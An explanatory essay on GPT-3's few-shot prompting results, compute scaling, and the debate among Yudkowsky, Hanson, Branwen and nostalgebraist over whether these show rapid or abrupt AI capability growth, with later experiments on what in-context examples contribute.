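# Whether GPT-3's few-shot ability shows that AI capability grows rapidly with compute or small algorithmic gains

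## What GPT-3 was and what few-shot prompting means

GPT-3, which the AI company OpenAI introduced in 2020, is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It could attempt a new task, such as translating a sentence or adding two numbers, from a short written instruction and a few solved examples, with no further training. In July 2020 early users got it to write small working programs from descriptions in plain English. Some observers took this breadth as evidence that AI systems become more capable and general very quickly as computing power grows or algorithms improve slightly, and that an abrupt change would follow. Others answered that the results were narrow, brittle or in line with existing trends. The measurements behind the argument come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced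 the model.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In GPT-3 a token averages about 0.7 of a word. The network uses the tokens it is given to compute a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and runs the network again. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,400 words. This limit, called the context window, restricts how many examples a prompt can include.

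GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that determine how the network computes its predictions. Training runs the network over real text, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The measure of error is called the loss, and lower is better. If the network gave the true next token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*. A model's loss is the average over a large body of text it did not train on. A model that always gave the true token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30.

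GPT-3 was not trained specifically to translate or do arithmetic. Its training text came mostly from the web. A filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made up 60% of the training mix, and the rest was books, English Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit. Any ability GPT-3 has to do sums or solve riddles developed because it helped the model predict this kind of text.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training uses, and there is a simple way to estimate it, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another four. That makes six operations per parameter per token.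 GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues use the unrounded figure of 174.6 billion parameters and get 3.14 × 10²³ operations. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about ten years to finish them. The same machine would have trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, in weeks. The formula leaves out the computation for attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, but for models of this type that is usually less than a tenth of the total. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) still treats the formula as the common approximation.

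### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts

Before GPT-3, developers usually made a language model good at a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a chosen dataset to change its parameters. Fine-tuning works well on many benchmarks, but every new task needs its own dataset, typically of thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The model may also learn quirks of that dataset that make its benchmark score overstate its ability at the task.

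Brown and colleagues left the parameters alone and changed only the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. One of their tasks was to undo an anagram in which only the first and last letters are still in place. A zero-shot prompt gives an instruction and no solved example:

```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
skicts =
```

The right continuation is "sticks". A one-shot prompt adds a single solved example:

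```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
criroptuon = corruption
skicts =
```

Few-shot prompting puts in several, usually between 10 and 100, or as many as the context window holds:

```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
criroptuon = corruption
gdraen = garden
wnetir = winter
skicts =
```

For this task the real few-shot prompts held 100 solved words. With fine-tuning, the solved words would instead go into a further round of training, after which the prompt could shrink to the bare problem:

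```
skicts =
```

The paper does not include a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, which its authors left to later work. In the three prompted settings, any benefit from the examples arises while the network processes the prompt and does not last once the prompt is gone. This is called in-context learning, which means doing a task better because of what is in the prompt. Despite the word "learning", the term covers both learning the task from the prompt and recognising it, as a footnote in the paper explains.

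Scoring varied by task. On arithmetic and anagrams, the model had to write out the exact answer. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers compared the probability the model gave to each option and counted the most likely one as its answer. Most of the headline figures are few-shot, although the researchers considered one-shot, or sometimes even zero-shot, the fairest comparison with people, who rarely need many examples to understand a task.

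### Eight models, one design

GPT-3 was the largest of eight models, the smallest of which had 125 million parameters. All eight trained on 300 billion tokens, so compute rose in proportion to size, and the largest model used about 1,400 times as much compute as the smallest. The architecture was the same as GPT-2's except for a sparser pattern of attention in alternate layers. The training data was also larger and more varied than GPT-2's, so comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 mixes several causes. Claims about the effect of scale alone should therefore rest on the comparison among the eight models, which is much cleaner.

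Kaplan and colleagues had already found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models, data and compute grow. GPT-3 stayed close to that trend over a further hundredfold increase in compute. The newer finding was that larger models gained more from examples in the prompt. Averaged over 42 benchmarks that report accuracy, zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size, and few-shot scores rose faster. Brown and colleagues advise against treating this average as a rigorous benchmark, and it combines very different tests.

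LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, shows the pattern more clearly. The few-shot version presents the task as filling in a blank. From zero-shot to few-shot, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 42.7% to 22.0%, while GPT-3's rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, about 18 points above the previous record. A single example lowered even GPT-3's accuracy, to 72.5%.

Few-shot prompting did not generally beat fine-tuning. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A fine-tuned BERT-Large, a Google model with about a five-hundredth of the parameters, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. GPT-3 was new in that one unmodified model could do so many things passably. It also wrote short news articles that readers could tell apart from human ones only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

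### Arithmetic, anagrams and analogies

The arithmetic results attracted the most attention. Each test had 2,000 random problems. With 50 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100% of 2-digit additions right, 80.2% of 3-digit ones, 25.5% of 4-digit ones and about 10% of 5-digit ones. It got 29.2% of 2-digit multiplications right and 21.3% of problems that combine three single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5).

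The smaller models could do very little of this. The percentages below are for 2-digit addition.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 1.1 | 12.1 | 8.9 |
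| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

The last column looks like an ability that appears suddenly as models grow. Five models are nearly useless, a sixth is poor, the 13-billion-parameter model gets about half the sums right and GPT-3 gets all of them. Since 2022, researchers have disputed why the scores rise so abruptly when the loss does not. Two features of the table call for care. The last increase in size is more than thirteenfold, while every other is less than threefold, so the table doesn't show where between 13 and 175 billion parameters the remaining gain came. The 13-billion model also did better with one example than with fifty, 73.0% against 55.5%, so the "half of 2-digit sums" that people quote for it depends partly on the prompt.

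The anagrams were one of five word-manipulation tasks, each with 10,000 words. The researchers chose these tasks because they were unlikely to have appeared in the training text.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove symbols inserted between letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Undo an anagram, first two and last two letters fixed | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Restore a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
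| Undo an anagram, first and last letters fixed | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Reverse a word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The examples make a large difference on these tasks, and Brown and colleagues took that as a sign that the model really does learn the tasks from the prompt. All five tasks are awkward for a model that receives text in tokens, because it has to work out how a token is spelled before it can rearrange the letters. No model of any size could reverse a word, which is odd given the other results, because people find reversing a word easier than solving an anagram.

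On 374 multiple-choice analogies of the kind once used in the SAT, the American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65.2% few-shot, 59.1% one-shot and 53.7% zero-shot. Random guessing would score 20%. The few-shot and one-shot scores are above the 57% average that the GPT-3 paper gives for college applicants, but that average is an estimate, because no group of applicants took this set of questions. Turney and Littman calculated it in *Corpus-based Learning of Analogies and Semantic Relations* (2005) from the mean score on the whole verbal section, assuming that the analogies were about as hard as the other questions. They thought the estimate might be slightly too high.

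Earlier methods had already made progress on these analogy questions without a large neural network. Turney and Littman scored 47% by counting how often pairs of words turned up in phrases like "X of Y" on the web. Another method based on text statistics reached a near-average 56.1% in 2005, according to *Analogy perception applied to seven tests of word comprehension* (2011). Unlike these methods, GPT-3 was not built for analogies.

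### Where GPT-3 did badly

GPT-3 scored close to chance on some tests. In ANLI, a model must decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither, and the questions were selected because language models get them wrong. Guessing gives 33%. With few-shot prompts, GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds, while the smaller models stayed at chance. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, and guessing gives 50%.

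GPT-3's results on reading comprehension tests were uneven. It scored within a few points of humans on CoQA, a conversational test. On the high-school part of RACE, a set of English exam questions, it scored 46.8% against 90.0% for the best fine-tuned system. On QuAC, which imitates a student questioning a teacher about a text, it scored 44.3 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, 13 points below an early baseline from a much smaller model.

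Brown and colleagues noticed that many of the failures involve comparing two pieces of text or rereading a long passage. They suggested that the design might be the cause, since GPT-3 processes text strictly from left to right, while many competing fine-tuned models use context on both sides of a word. If so, adding compute to the same design would be an inefficient way to fix the problem. The paper has no experiment that tests this.

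### Memorisation, limits and an open question

A model trained on much of the web may have seen the test answers. To check this for arithmetic, the researchers searched the training data for their 3-digit problems, written with a plus or minus sign or in words. They found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also often got answers wrong by failing to carry a 1, which looks more like an error in calculation than in recall. This is decent evidence against the simplest kind of memorising, a stored list of sums. It is weaker evidence against subtler kinds, because the search would miss the same sum in a price list or a table.

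OpenAI had meant to remove the other benchmarks' test material from the training data, but a bug in the filter left some of it in, and retraining cost too much. Instead, OpenAI re-scored GPT-3 on only the questions that shared no long run of words with the training text. This strict test excluded more than half the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores barely changed. The researchers marked two sets of results as suspect and dropped several others.

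"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also describes GPT-3's limits. The model repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost the thread in long passages. It had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge, and it needed far more text than a person reads or hears in a lifetime. Despite their striking evidence for scale, the authors expected that scaling up pure text prediction would at some point run into limits. They named learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning and training on images as ways past them.

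Brown and colleagues also left open what few-shot prompting does. The model might learn a new task from scratch as it processes the examples, or the examples might only indicate which of the many tasks it learned in training it should perform. They thought GPT-3 probably fell at different points between these extremes for different tasks. Unscrambling words and using invented ones looked like learning from the examples, while translation must have been learned in training. Arithmetic scores fell when they removed the examples, which suggested to them that the model was adapting to the task or "at the very least" recognizing it.

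## The argument of July 2020 from GPT-3 to rapid capability growth

The argument started when Sharif Shameem, a developer outside OpenAI, used GPT-3 to write web pages. He had access because OpenAI began letting people on a waiting list send prompts to the model over the internet in the summer of 2020.

### Shameem's demonstrations and Yudkowsky's claim

Shameem first built a layout generator. A user typed a description of a page, GPT-3 wrote the code in JSX, a notation that mixes page structure with JavaScript, and Shameem's program displayed the result. One description asked for five buttons, each with a random colour and a number between 1 and 10, and another described Google's home page. A little later, according to Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a newsletter round-up from that summer, he got GPT-3 to write working apps in React, a JavaScript library for interactive pages. One app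 let the user add to or subtract from a balance, and another was a very simple to-do list. Such apps are harder to write than layouts because the code has to store data, change it when the user clicks and show the new value. GPT-3's code often ran unchanged or after minor fixes, but these were chosen examples, given without a success rate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had long warned that AI might become dangerous suddenly, responded on Twitter. He pointed out that GPT-3 had no specific training on this problem, and so claimed the case and the trend as "a substantial victory of my model over @robinhanson's model". Robin Hanson, an economist, had been arguing with him about the speed of AI progress since 2008. Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson disputed the direction in which the new evidence should move people's beliefs.

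The discussion of the tweet on LessWrong, a forum where many people debate AI risk, quotes no reply from Hanson, but he had answered a similar claim in 2018. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go without studying human games. Hanson replied that one big advance should barely change anyone's estimate of how big advances usually are, just as one big earthquake should barely change estimates of how often big earthquakes happen. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed testing whether machine learning progresses in unusually large lumps by checking whether its citations are more concentrated in a few papers than in other fields, and he expected to find no such difference. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview summary, lists examples of big, lumpy innovations among the things he wanted to see more work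 on.

By that standard, GPT-3 is hard to classify, because the demonstrations don't show whether it is the second lump after AlphaGo Zero or just the result of using a hundred times more compute.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's tweet left out most of the reasoning, and a LessWrong commenter filled it in that month. Slightly shortened, the reconstruction goes:

1. GPT-3 is general enough to write a functioning app from a short prompt, although it is a relatively unstructured network with no hand-coded representation of app-writing. People did not expect this.
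2. This suggests that machine learning models gain capability and generality very rapidly with more computing power or minor improvements to algorithms.
3. So there will eventually be a relatively abrupt switch to a new growth mode, when these models scale all the way to general intelligence.

The commenter also concluded that a system can be highly useful and goal-directed without any robust guarantee that its goals match human values.

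The commenter claimed that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) built roughly along the lines of a GPT-6 had become a real possibility, but did not predict that a model called GPT-6 would be the first AGI. AGI here means software about as competent as people across nearly all mental work.

This reader's version of Yudkowsky's argument differs from his older one. In 2008 he expected the speed to come from an AI improving its own design, but OpenAI's engineers made GPT-3 more capable by making it larger. Yudkowsky later called it a "weird surprise" that capabilities had scaled so far without self-improvement. He also thought this made it more plausible that AI could spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any runaway process began. GPT-3 therefore supports his view about generality much more directly than his view about what would cause a sudden takeoff.

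### What Hanson and Yudkowsky had predicted

Yudkowsky and Hanson began their dispute on the blog Overcoming Bias and continued it in a live debate in 2011 and in summary essays until 2013. Yudkowsky expected what he called FOOM, in which a single AI becomes far more capable than anything around it within weeks or hours. Hanson also expected very fast growth once machines could do most human work, but he thought it would spread across the whole economy, with no one system far ahead.

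Much of the disagreement was about how many insights separated the AI of 2008 from human-level AI. Yudkowsky guessed about ten, and perhaps only one or two important ones. Hanson thought that powerful new architectures were rare and that most useful tools needed thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the importance of content, the knowledge and practices that people have accumulated over history. Hanson thought it mattered so much that if people with somewhat better brains started again alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them. He saw promise in Cyc, a project whose staff enter facts into a database by hand. Yudkowsky thought a good enough architecture could do without much of this content. He later offered AlphaGo Zero as proof, since it was trained without centuries of human Go knowledge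 and played better as a result.

Their positions on general methods are less clear. Yudkowsky argued that a machine able to replace a human researcher in one field would need to be able to learn many other jobs too. Hanson compared the range of abilities an AGI would need to that of a whole nation, and a Go program's range to that of one firm's product, so he expected AGI to take a great many teams. Yudkowsky later said that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist", and that GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised further than even Yudkowsky himself had argued.

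In 2023 a LessWrong writer went through the roughly 700 pages of the debate and scored the predictions, judging which man's view would have left a believer less surprised by the following fifteen years.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | 2023 verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or a scanned human brain running on a computer? | AI | The brain, marginally | Yudkowsky, weakly |
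| Can AI systems easily share what they learn? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one system spread to others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on algorithms or on hardware? | Algorithms | Hardware and content | Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human content? | Much less than people think | Very much | Unclear, leaning to Hanson |
| Will a few insights be enough? | Yes | No | Depends on the reading |

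The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead, but thought a reader could reasonably score it anywhere from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. The hardware question matters most for GPT-3. In 2008 Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a then-current desktop computer, and maybe on one from 1996. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods "more vigorously", which is a fair description of how OpenAI got from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

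Yudkowsky remembered making an argument about generality, that people can design cars although evolution gave them no brain region for it. The reviewer searched the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" but did not find the argument. Perhaps he made it elsewhere, but the reviewer would not award him the point without a clear prediction in the text.

Several commenters disputed the scores. One would have given Yudkowsky the question about sharing, because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, and Hanson the question about content, because the most useful systems rely heavily on imitating people. Another thought that researchers in 2008 with the recipe for a small GPT model could have built a working one within a year, but that with 2023 hardware and no recipe they would have needed many years to reach GPT-3. That would make ideas the bottleneck, as Yudkowsky had thought.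 Commenters also disagreed about the number of insights. The reviewer had cited OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, who described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3. One reader answered that the main difference was far more compute, and bet that a very simple program with at most two new insights would match GPT-4 within two or three years.

A later review of the post made the best point, which is that a prediction may never have been a forecast if people still seriously dispute whether it came true after the events. The old statements are too vague for either man to claim victory on the questions GPT-3 was supposed to decide, namely the number of insights and the generality of simple designs. GPT-3 looks better for Hanson on content and hardware, because it learned from an enormous amount of human writing and needed a great deal of computing.

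### The scaling hypothesis

The independent writer Gwern Branwen made a stronger argument that did not depend on the old debate. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, first written in 2020 and revised since, describes a strong form of the idea, in which researchers who have an architecture that works at any size can train ever larger networks on varied data. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak form, which the essay attributes to DeepMind, large networks are necessary, but researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

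Branwen argues that predicting text should lead to intelligence because a model that has learned vocabulary and grammar can improve further only on the harder parts of text, such as keeping track of who is alive in a story or what happens to ice cream in a freezer. The argument uses the loss, measured here in bits per character. A guess between two equally likely options has a loss of one bit, and a random guess among the 256 possible values of a byte has a loss of 8. Learning which letters are common reduces the loss to about 5 bits, and learning words reduces it to between 3 and 4. Sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits, and people score about 0.7.

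These later gains can correct mistakes that any reader would notice, yet they barely change the average loss. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that guesses blindly between "he" and "she" incurs one extra bit of loss. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character. Branwen concludes that the last fractions of a bit matter most, because they depend on reasoning and knowledge of the world.

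Branwen also suggests how a new ability could appear late in training. A network memorises sums first, because storing thousands of them in a lookup table is easier than learning to add. With enough examples, the table becomes too large, and an addition procedure becomes the simpler way to predict the text. The change inside the network may be fairly sudden. This was a conjecture about GPT-3, and Branwen did not examine the model's internals to check it.

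Branwen had not found this reasoning convincing before GPT-3, because a model might have needed more text than exists, or used all its capacity on facts without learning to reason. Branwen's view changed because the loss kept falling as predicted. Branwen had expected the curve to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 passed that size without any visible bend.

The essay projects the trend forward with a formula from the GPT-3 paper:

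loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. A model trained with a thousand times as much compute would have a loss of about 1.24, which is 28% lower.

Branwen compares this with GPT-2, whose loss the essay gives as 3.3, and concludes that GPT-3 had halved it. The comparison mixes units, because the 3.3 is in base-2 logarithms and the formula uses natural logarithms. GPT-2's loss is 2.30 in natural logarithms, so the drop to GPT-3 was about a quarter. The two figures also come from different test texts. The correction slightly helps Branwen's case, because the next thousandfold increase would lower the loss by 0.49, not far short of the 0.57 between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But nobody knew what a model with that loss would be able to do,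 including Branwen, who asked that question in the essay and answered, "I don't know."

### The overhang

A trend in compute matters only if someone pays to continue it, and Branwen argued that GPT-3 had been cheap. Training it cost perhaps $5 million and took only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero. Branwen estimated that models with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million, even with no improvement in methods.

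People called this situation an overhang. The hardware and money for much larger models already existed, so once GPT-3 had shown that the method worked, a company could jump ahead without waiting for chips to get cheaper. Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020) quotes budget figures from a widely read post of that July. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment. The post rounded the total to $100 billion and called it entirely plausible that a company would spend $1 billion or more to scale GPT up another 100-fold.

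The weak point of the argument was whether anyone would want to train larger models. Branwen thought Google and DeepMind had the computers and the staff, and mainly lacked the belief in scaling. Other LessWrong users doubted that there was a business case. One could not see what Google would use GPT-3 for, because it would cost much more to run than the text prediction already in Gmail. By late October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, no other organisation had announced a comparable dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. The largest dense model from another organisation was still Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters.

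Companies did spend the money, but more slowly than "right now" implied. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen reported that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain had made scaling a priority. Branwen also predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. A later note calls this the most important wrong prediction in the essay, because the launch of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT frightened those companies into releasing theirs. So the overhang was real, but knowing that it existed was little help in predicting when companies would use it.

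### From one model to a rate of growth

The weakest step in the reconstruction is the one from the first premise to the second. Shameem's apps show what one model could do in July 2020, but capability could have reached that level through rapid growth or through slower growth over a longer period. To show rapid growth, someone would have to give the same prompts to smaller and larger models and record how often each one succeeded.

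People's surprise at GPT-3 does not show that AI capability grew quickly, because they may not have been paying attention. Branwen was surprised that an old trend had continued, which if anything is evidence of steady progress.

"Rapidly" can also mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

Rapid growth can mean a large gain per unit of compute. The eight GPT-3 models are suitable evidence for this, and they show that the answer depends heavily on the measure. GPT-3 used about 13 times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter model. By the formula above, that should lower the loss by roughly 12%, but few-shot accuracy on 2-digit addition rose from 55.5% to 100%. Doubling compute lowers the loss by only about 3%, so anyone who calls this rapid has to argue, as Branwen does, that small falls in loss bring large gains in ability, and then check that on tasks people care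 about. OpenAI published suitable measurements for programming in 2021.

The reconstruction also mentions "minor algorithm improvements", but GPT-3 is almost no evidence about those because its architecture is nearly the same as GPT-2's. To measure the effect of better algorithms, researchers have to change the method while holding compute fixed, or find how much less compute the new method needs for the same result. Branwen called GPT-3's design obsolete and expected easy gains from replacing it, but this was a forecast rather than a measurement.

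Rapid growth can also mean rapid growth per year, which is the gain per doubling of compute multiplied by the number of doublings in a year, plus whatever better algorithms add. According to the 2023 review, the compute used in machine learning training runs doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. A company that used up the overhang by spending more could do it sooner, so even a modest gain per doubling might look very fast when measured per year. The company could not do this many times. If the first hundredfold increase cost $1 billion, a second at the same prices would cost $100 billion, the whole yearly budget in the overhang post. The relevant evidence is a dated series of the best models' results on fixed tasks, with separate records of spending, hardware prices and algorithms. Without those records, it is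 hard to tell a lasting rate from a one-off burst of spending.

Finally, it can mean abruptly, which is the sense the third step depends on. Fast growth need not be abrupt. If each year brings the same large gain, people can predict the next one. An abrupt change is a break from the earlier trend, so the best evidence would be a result far above a forecast that someone made in advance from earlier models. Testing models of closely spaced sizes would also help, since a jump between two distant sizes may hide a smooth rise. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued over this question at length in 2021.

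Hanson also expects a switch to a new growth mode, so such a switch would not by itself favor Yudkowsky's view over his. Hanson (2023) wrote *AI risk, again* in response to the alarm over ChatGPT. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes his forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably go through a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, and then double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. Hanson expects the transition to be broad because single innovations are usually tiny relative to the whole economy.

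A reader of his 2018 post raised a good objection to inferring smooth results from small innovations. Many small advances led up to the first nuclear bomb, and none produced an explosion alone, but together they took the yield from nothing to 22 kilotons. AI capability could jump in the same way if some valuable ability, such as doing a whole job unsupervised, needs many parts to work at once. Counting innovations or citations would then miss the jump. Researchers would have to measure performance on the parts and on the whole job separately, across a series of models, and see whether performance on the whole job stays near zero while the parts improve.

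## Whether GPT-3 learned from its examples or recalled its training text

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the examples in a prompt or only recognises tasks it picked up in training. The argument from GPT-3's breadth depends on the answer, and researchers have been running experiments to find out since.

### The critique of May 2020

Days after the GPT-3 paper came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) complained in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* that OpenAI's researchers seemed uninterested in whether the model learns from the examples in its prompt. The complaint came from an enthusiastic user of GPT-2.

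The GPT-3 paper has many graphs of scores against model size, but he found only two of scores against the number of examples. One is for the language-understanding tasks of SuperGLUE. He read it as showing an improvement from no examples to one, followed by "a pretty flat line". Brown and colleagues describe the same curve as improving steadily up to 32 examples, and note that GPT-3 needs fewer than eight per task to outscore the fine-tuned BERT-Large. A slow, steady rise would fit both descriptions, and the graph has no error bars. The other graph is for removing stray symbols from a word, a task where larger models gain more from each added example. He found this result more impressive but doubted that it mattered much for understanding language.

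He thought the paper's best evidence was a test with made-up words, which was given too little prominence. One prompt defined "to farduddle" as to jump up and down really fast, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence about a little sister who got excited and "started doing these crazy farduddles". GPT-3 must have learned the meaning from the prompt, because the word was made up. But by his count the researchers tried this only six times. It worked every time, but they did not go on to measure the ability properly or compare model sizes.

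### Real and invented arithmetic

His main argument was about addition. If GPT-3 calculates sums rather than recalling them, it might have learned ordinary arithmetic from the numbers in its training text, in which case it should not need examples to find out what "+" means. Or it might have a general ability to reason about abstract systems, so that it could also learn an invented arithmetic where "+" means something else. Examples would then matter a great deal, but he thought such an ability would be a "wild" thing to find in a text predictor, and he doubted that OpenAI's researchers believed GPT-3 had it.

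He guessed that they had a compromise in mind, in which the model learns how to add during training and the prompt shows that it should add. But he saw little point in giving fifty examples if so, because someone who can already add would not need that many to understand the request.

A small calculation supports him. Suppose a model learned many tasks in training and uses the prompt to work out which one applies. If each example is ten times as likely under the right task as under its nearest rival, three examples shift the odds by a factor of a thousand, and after fifty the right task is almost certain. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved a more general result. They assumed that the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, and showed that a model can then master any of those tasks from a limited number of examples without changing its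 parameters. They concluded that in this setting, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. The proof covers only tasks in the mixture, so it can't rule out that a real model also learns others.

GPT-3's scores only partly fit the idea that it uses examples to recognize a task it learned in training. On 2-digit addition, one example helped almost as much as fifty. But on 3-digit addition, GPT-3 got 65.5% with one example and 80.2% with fifty. Recognition alone does not obviously explain that gain. Perhaps a long run of correct sums makes GPT-3 more likely to answer correctly, since the web also has plenty of wrong sums.

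### The replies, and what he later withdrew

Many readers on LessWrong disagreed. One listed tasks on which the smaller models had made little or no progress and GPT-3 did much better, including arithmetic and ANLI, which tests whether a statement follows from a passage. The commenter took this as evidence that general reasoning ability was emerging with scale. nostalgebraist reexamined the graphs and thought the jumps looked like noise. That is hard to accept for the third round of ANLI, because Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation at 1.2 points and GPT-3 scored about seven points above chance. But such a jump doesn't show whether GPT-3 learned from its examples or recognized something from its training text, since a larger model may simply have absorbed more in training.

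Another reader argued that general reasoning was the simplest explanation for GPT-3's success at arithmetic, analogies and new words. The reply was that analogies and new words are matters of language, so they are weak evidence of an ability to reason about abstract systems in general. A third reader thought the improvement from zero-shot to few-shot arithmetic almost settled the matter, since it happens entirely while the model reads the prompt. But the model also recognises tasks while reading the prompt, so the improvement could come from recognising a task it had already learned in training.

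A good idea from the exchange was to compare GPT-3's performance on real and invented arithmetic. One commenter suggested a made-up operation "@", with examples such as 3@7 = 8 and 4@4 = 3. Another warned that plenty of people would also fail, which is why IQ tests contain such puzzles.

In a later note under the post, nostalgebraist withdrew several complaints. He no longer cared whether the model deserved the name GPT-3, and he accepted that it was useful to know what happens at such a scale, even if the answer is "nothing especially novel". He had assumed that OpenAI meant few-shot prompting only as a demonstration, and he was surprised when it opened GPT-3 to outside developers. He kept his central criticism, that calling few-shot prompting a kind of learning had caused a lot of confusion, and he thought the newer evidence was against describing it that way.

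Some informal evidence comes from the comments on nostalgebraist's *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), where the user janus described getting GPT-3 to sort lists of five whole numbers. It got 28% right with a plain description of the task and no examples, 50% with ten solved examples, and 76% with a prompt in the style of Python documentation and no examples. The documentation style contains no extra information about how to sort, so GPT-3 must already have had most of the ability, and ten examples were a poor way to bring it out. janus still thought GPT-3 sometimes learns from a prompt, because it also keeps track of new facts in a story, such as a character's personality.

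nostalgebraist went further and doubted that GPT-3 had a sorting procedure at all. He suspected that it had compressed memories of many programming tutorials with short lists in them, and that a sort of average over these usually comes out sorted. His reason was that the ability came and went with the wording of the prompt, unlike GPT-3's grammar, which is dependable. That is a reasonable clue, but neither he nor janus had looked inside the model.

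### Examples with wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues ran a more systematic test in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). A normal prompt for judging film reviews, for example, pairs each sample review with its correct label, "positive" or "negative". The researchers replaced these labels with random ones. A model that learned the task from the examples should then have failed, because the labels were unrelated to the reviews.

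The experiments covered six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, and 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. GPT-3 was tested on only six of the datasets because of the budget. The prompts normally held 16 examples. Correctly labeled examples improved scores over no examples, but replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of having examples on multiple-choice tasks, though its classification score fell by nearly 10%. Adding more examples after the first eight hardly helped.

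Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the prompt to find out why the examples helped. Replacing the sample texts with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. Giving only the texts or only the labels was about as bad as giving no examples. So the models were getting the topic, the possible answers and the layout from the prompt, but mostly not the rule that connects a text to its answer.

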